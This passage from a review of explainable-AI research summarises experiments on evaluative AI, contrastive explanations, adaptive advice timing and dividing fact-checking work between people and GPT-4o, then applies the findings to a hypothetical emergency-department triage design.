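Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his "evaluative AI", the system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but need not recommend any. The person chooses an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion, for which the system might present melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with evidence for and against each.

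Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in the price band with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it)

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20 percent of the others. Newness then triples the odds of a high price, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. If a plain kitchen halves the odds, its weight is about −0.7. The two weights add up to 0.4, which raises the odds by half. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent within each group of houses, which is rarely exactly true.

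One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported, and a third group saw the evidence on all three prices but no recommendation. The AI was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
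| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gap | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |

Evidence on all the options made people much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and people took no longer. Their probability estimates were also more accurate, though still less accurate than answering 50 percent every time.

The benefit of showing evidence on all three prices depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, this evidence lowered agreement with the AI's right answers by about 7 percentage points and with its wrong answers by about 21. If those effects stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains once the AI was right more than about 76 percent of the time. The threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price still has to choose between the other two and may choose the wrong one.

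Evidence can also point to the wrong answer. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, the evidence on one house favoured a medium price, but the house had sold for a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose the medium price.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. The 375 participants, all in Germany, used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income. A simple statistical model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. The error score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

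| | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but the three groups with evidence were clearly slower. When people had to request the evidence, 63 percent opened all of it. Many of the others opened only some, so making evidence optional did not ensure that people used it selectively and well.

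Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Half the recommendations in the house-price experiment were wrong, so hiding them was likely to help. The income model was right 75 percent of the time, close to the accuracy at which hiding its recommendations should stop helping. The income question also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Miller's design is more useful when there are several plausible diagnoses, and neither experiment tested that situation with doctors.

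An AI can also supply arguments that a person has left out. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, eight of the essay writers first argued only against the polluting company's offer. They later added an average of 2.22 arguments for the offer that also appeared in the chatbot's replies, although they may have thought of some of these themselves.

Ruling out bad options may help people more than presenting evidence about good ones. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI agent narrowed the possible actions and the player chose from those left. Players with this help did about 30 percent better than players without it, and over 2 percent better than the AI playing alone. They achieved this complementarity even though the AI was much better at the game than people were, which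 has rarely happened when an AI gives advice with explanations. The players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, but they also couldn't choose an action it had removed. A hospital would want doctors to be able to restore a diagnosis the AI had removed, and the benefit might shrink if they did so often.

### Explaining the likely mistake

Most explanations justify the AI's answer regardless of what the person was about to answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had a system predict the answer a person would probably choose and explain why the AI's answer was different. If a nurse would probably blame asthma for a patient's breathlessness, the explanation might be that a clot fits better because the calf is swollen and there is no wheeze.

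In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide without the AI, compared with explanations that only justified its answer. Their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Over the longer term, skill affects users' control, because a doctor who can no longer diagnose without the AI has little basis for overruling it.

The method is risky when the person's likely answer is right and the AI's is wrong, because a contrastive explanation then gives the person reasons to reject their correct answer. Ordinary reasons already misled the medical students in that situation, and contrastive ones could mislead people more. A trial should report those cases separately.

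Hiding the AI's answer is another way to encourage learning. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Le and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was always right. In their own experiment, people who saw the evidence for a hidden answer often ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell what it supported.

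Helping people learn may also conflict with making their immediate decisions accurate. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically for an algorithm that chooses which information to show a person. The algorithm can choose information that works best with the person's current knowledge, or information that the person will learn to use better over time. A hospital that judged systems only on their first month would favour an algorithm that suits nurses' current knowledge, even if nurses would be more accurate after a year with one that helps them learn.

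### Deciding when and how much to explain

Explanations take time and help with only some decisions, so a system might vary them according to its confidence, the user's record or the urgency of the case. Wang and colleagues found in their review that researchers often neglect adaptability.

In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would adapt its explanations for emergency and military teams. Sensors would record brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. The system would use these to estimate the person's workload, stress and emotions, and then their trust in the AI, and would adjust the timing, length and form of its explanations to suit. An overloaded person would get a short summary such as "High certainty: obstacle detected", a stressed person would get a calming explanation early, and a disengaged person would get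 something visual or interactive.

The researchers present this as a conceptual framework for later development, not as a system they have tested on a team. Keeping messages short under heavy workload is sensible. But the framework is meant to sustain trust, which is the wrong goal when the AI performs badly. One of its rules is to offer corrective or reassuring explanations after poor performance to restore trust, yet a crew should trust a system less when it has just made several mistakes. Reassurance could also make hurried people rely even more on advice they see at the same time as the case.

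In *When not to help* (2025), a program learns when to advise a simulated user who loses interest if the AI gives advice too often. Over 100 simulated decisions, 91 percent were correct under a policy that withheld advice on familiar cases, compared with 85 percent when the AI always advised and 77 percent when it never did. The simulated user follows the researchers' equations, so the result shows what such a policy could achieve if those equations described real people.

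*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a program estimates what the user currently believes and remembers, then does nothing, suggests an action or reminds the user of something. The program learns by trial and error when a hint is useful enough to justify the interruption. Fixed rules determine the content of the hint. This method suits the ambulance crews because a reminder is often more useful to them than an argument.

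There is less evidence from real people. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which a system always showed the explanation but showed its recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right about the case. This reduced overreliance. The rule for habitual overreliers and the selective policies for medical students still need their own trials.

### Choosing what to disclose in fact-checking

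The most thorough test of adaptation concerns how much of the AI's confidence to disclose, not how to explain it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) asked people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements rated 70 percent likely were true.

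Their method needs only one curve, V(x), which gives the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI says that the probability of truth is x. The AI alone would be right with probability x if it answered "true", or 1 − x if it answered "false". A designer who cares only about accuracy should therefore give a statement to a person when

V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. When the AI's probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it. The curve also bent upwards, meaning that people did better with exact probabilities than with blurred ones. The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested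 all five on about 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

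The predictions were all within about 2 points of these results. GPT-4o would have scored 73.3 percent if it had decided everything itself. Dividing the statements between people and the AI therefore helped, but showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain ones added almost nothing. When people had to make every decision, showing them three levels of confidence worked as well as showing exact figures.

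Participants relied on the AI too little, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Cognitive forcing makes people accept less advice, so it would be the wrong remedy here. A designer needs to know which mistake users are making before choosing a remedy, and can use a measure such as V(x) to find out.

The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, estimates how accurate people would be with help from GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. That model alone scored 86.4 percent. People who saw its probability and made every decision would score an estimated 83.0 percent. The best division of work between people and the model would score an estimated 86.7 percent, with people deciding 13.9 percent of the statements. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. If the estimates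 are roughly right, having people make every decision now lowers accuracy on this task by more than 3 points.

The method offers little insight into written rationales because it assumes that only the probability affects people's answers, and a persuasive argument would break that assumption. It is also designed for accuracy, so it leaves out the value of having someone accountable for the decision.

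### A triage desk on two nights

A triage nurse decides how soon each patient in an emergency department needs to see a doctor. Suppose an AI suggests an urgency rating from the patient's record and vital signs, but the nurse still decides. The department wants one design for quiet nights and another for crowded ones. The worst error is to leave a seriously ill patient in the waiting room.

On a quiet night, the nurse enters a rating first. The AI's rating then appears with a confidence level (low, medium or high) and one line stating its basis. The breathless patient's line might read, "Can wait: normal oxygen, no travel recorded, calf not examined." These ten words take two or three seconds to read, and a nurse who has just heard about a long flight can see that the AI's rating doesn't account for it. The nurse can also open the evidence for and against the two likeliest ratings.

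On a crowded night, the AI's rating and the same line appear at once, and everything else stays behind a button. In the experiment with the aliens, answering first added 14 seconds per case under time pressure, which would come to 14 minutes for 60 patients. The system therefore asks the nurse to answer first only for patients the AI rates as able to wait, plus some others chosen at random so that the request doesn't reveal the AI's rating. With 20 patients who can wait and 10 others, the extra time would fall to 7 minutes.

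After the shift, the nurse reviews the cases in which their rating differed from the AI's, along with the doctors' eventual diagnoses. The nurse then has time to think through a contrastive explanation and can see from the diagnosis which rating was right.

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment described here tried the feature on people, though not at a triage desk. "Inferred" means that the choice follows from the experiments' results, and "untested" means that it is a guess.

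| Choice | Status | Measurement that would reveal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse answers first on quiet nights | Tested | Nurses accept as many of the AI's mistakes as when they see its rating first |
| Three levels of confidence | Tested | "High" ratings are wrong more often on crowded nights |
| Evidence for and against, on request | Tested, mixed results | Ratings are no better for a random half of patients whose evidence opens automatically |
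| One line stating what the rating rests on | Inferred | Nurses miss planted gaps in the record as often as without the line |
| Rating shown at once on crowded nights | Inferred | More seriously ill patients wait too long than with answer-first |
| Nurse answers first when the AI says a patient can wait | Untested | Nurses still accept most of the AI's underestimates |
| Queue length switches between the designs | Untested | Nurses accept more mistakes in the first quiet hour after a rush than on other quiet nights |
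| Contrastive review after the shift | Inferred | Nurses' ratings of practice cases without AI do not improve |

The department would not let the AI rate patients alone when it is confident, although the equivalent policy was the most accurate in the fact-checking experiment. Unlike a wrong verdict on a Wikipedia statement in that experiment, a wrong rating could harm someone. The nurse can also see and question the patient, which the AI cannot do.

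Average accuracy would be a poor test of these designs because it mostly reflects routine patients. The department should instead count how often nurses agree with the AI when it rates patients as less urgent than they are. If the AI underrates 2 percent of patients, a crowded night with 60 patients produces about 1.2 such cases. Detecting a fall in agreement from 60 to 45 percent with reasonable certainty takes about 340 of these cases, or roughly 280 crowded nights.

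A simulation would be quicker. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 participants listened to a narrator describe patients while a display showed each fact as it was mentioned. Each participant saw 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong. A department could similarly include simulated patients whom the system underrates, and reject a design that fails the test before any real patient depends on it. But a simulation can't show whether nurses would still read the line after six months, so the department would have to keep counting accepted underestimates on the ward.
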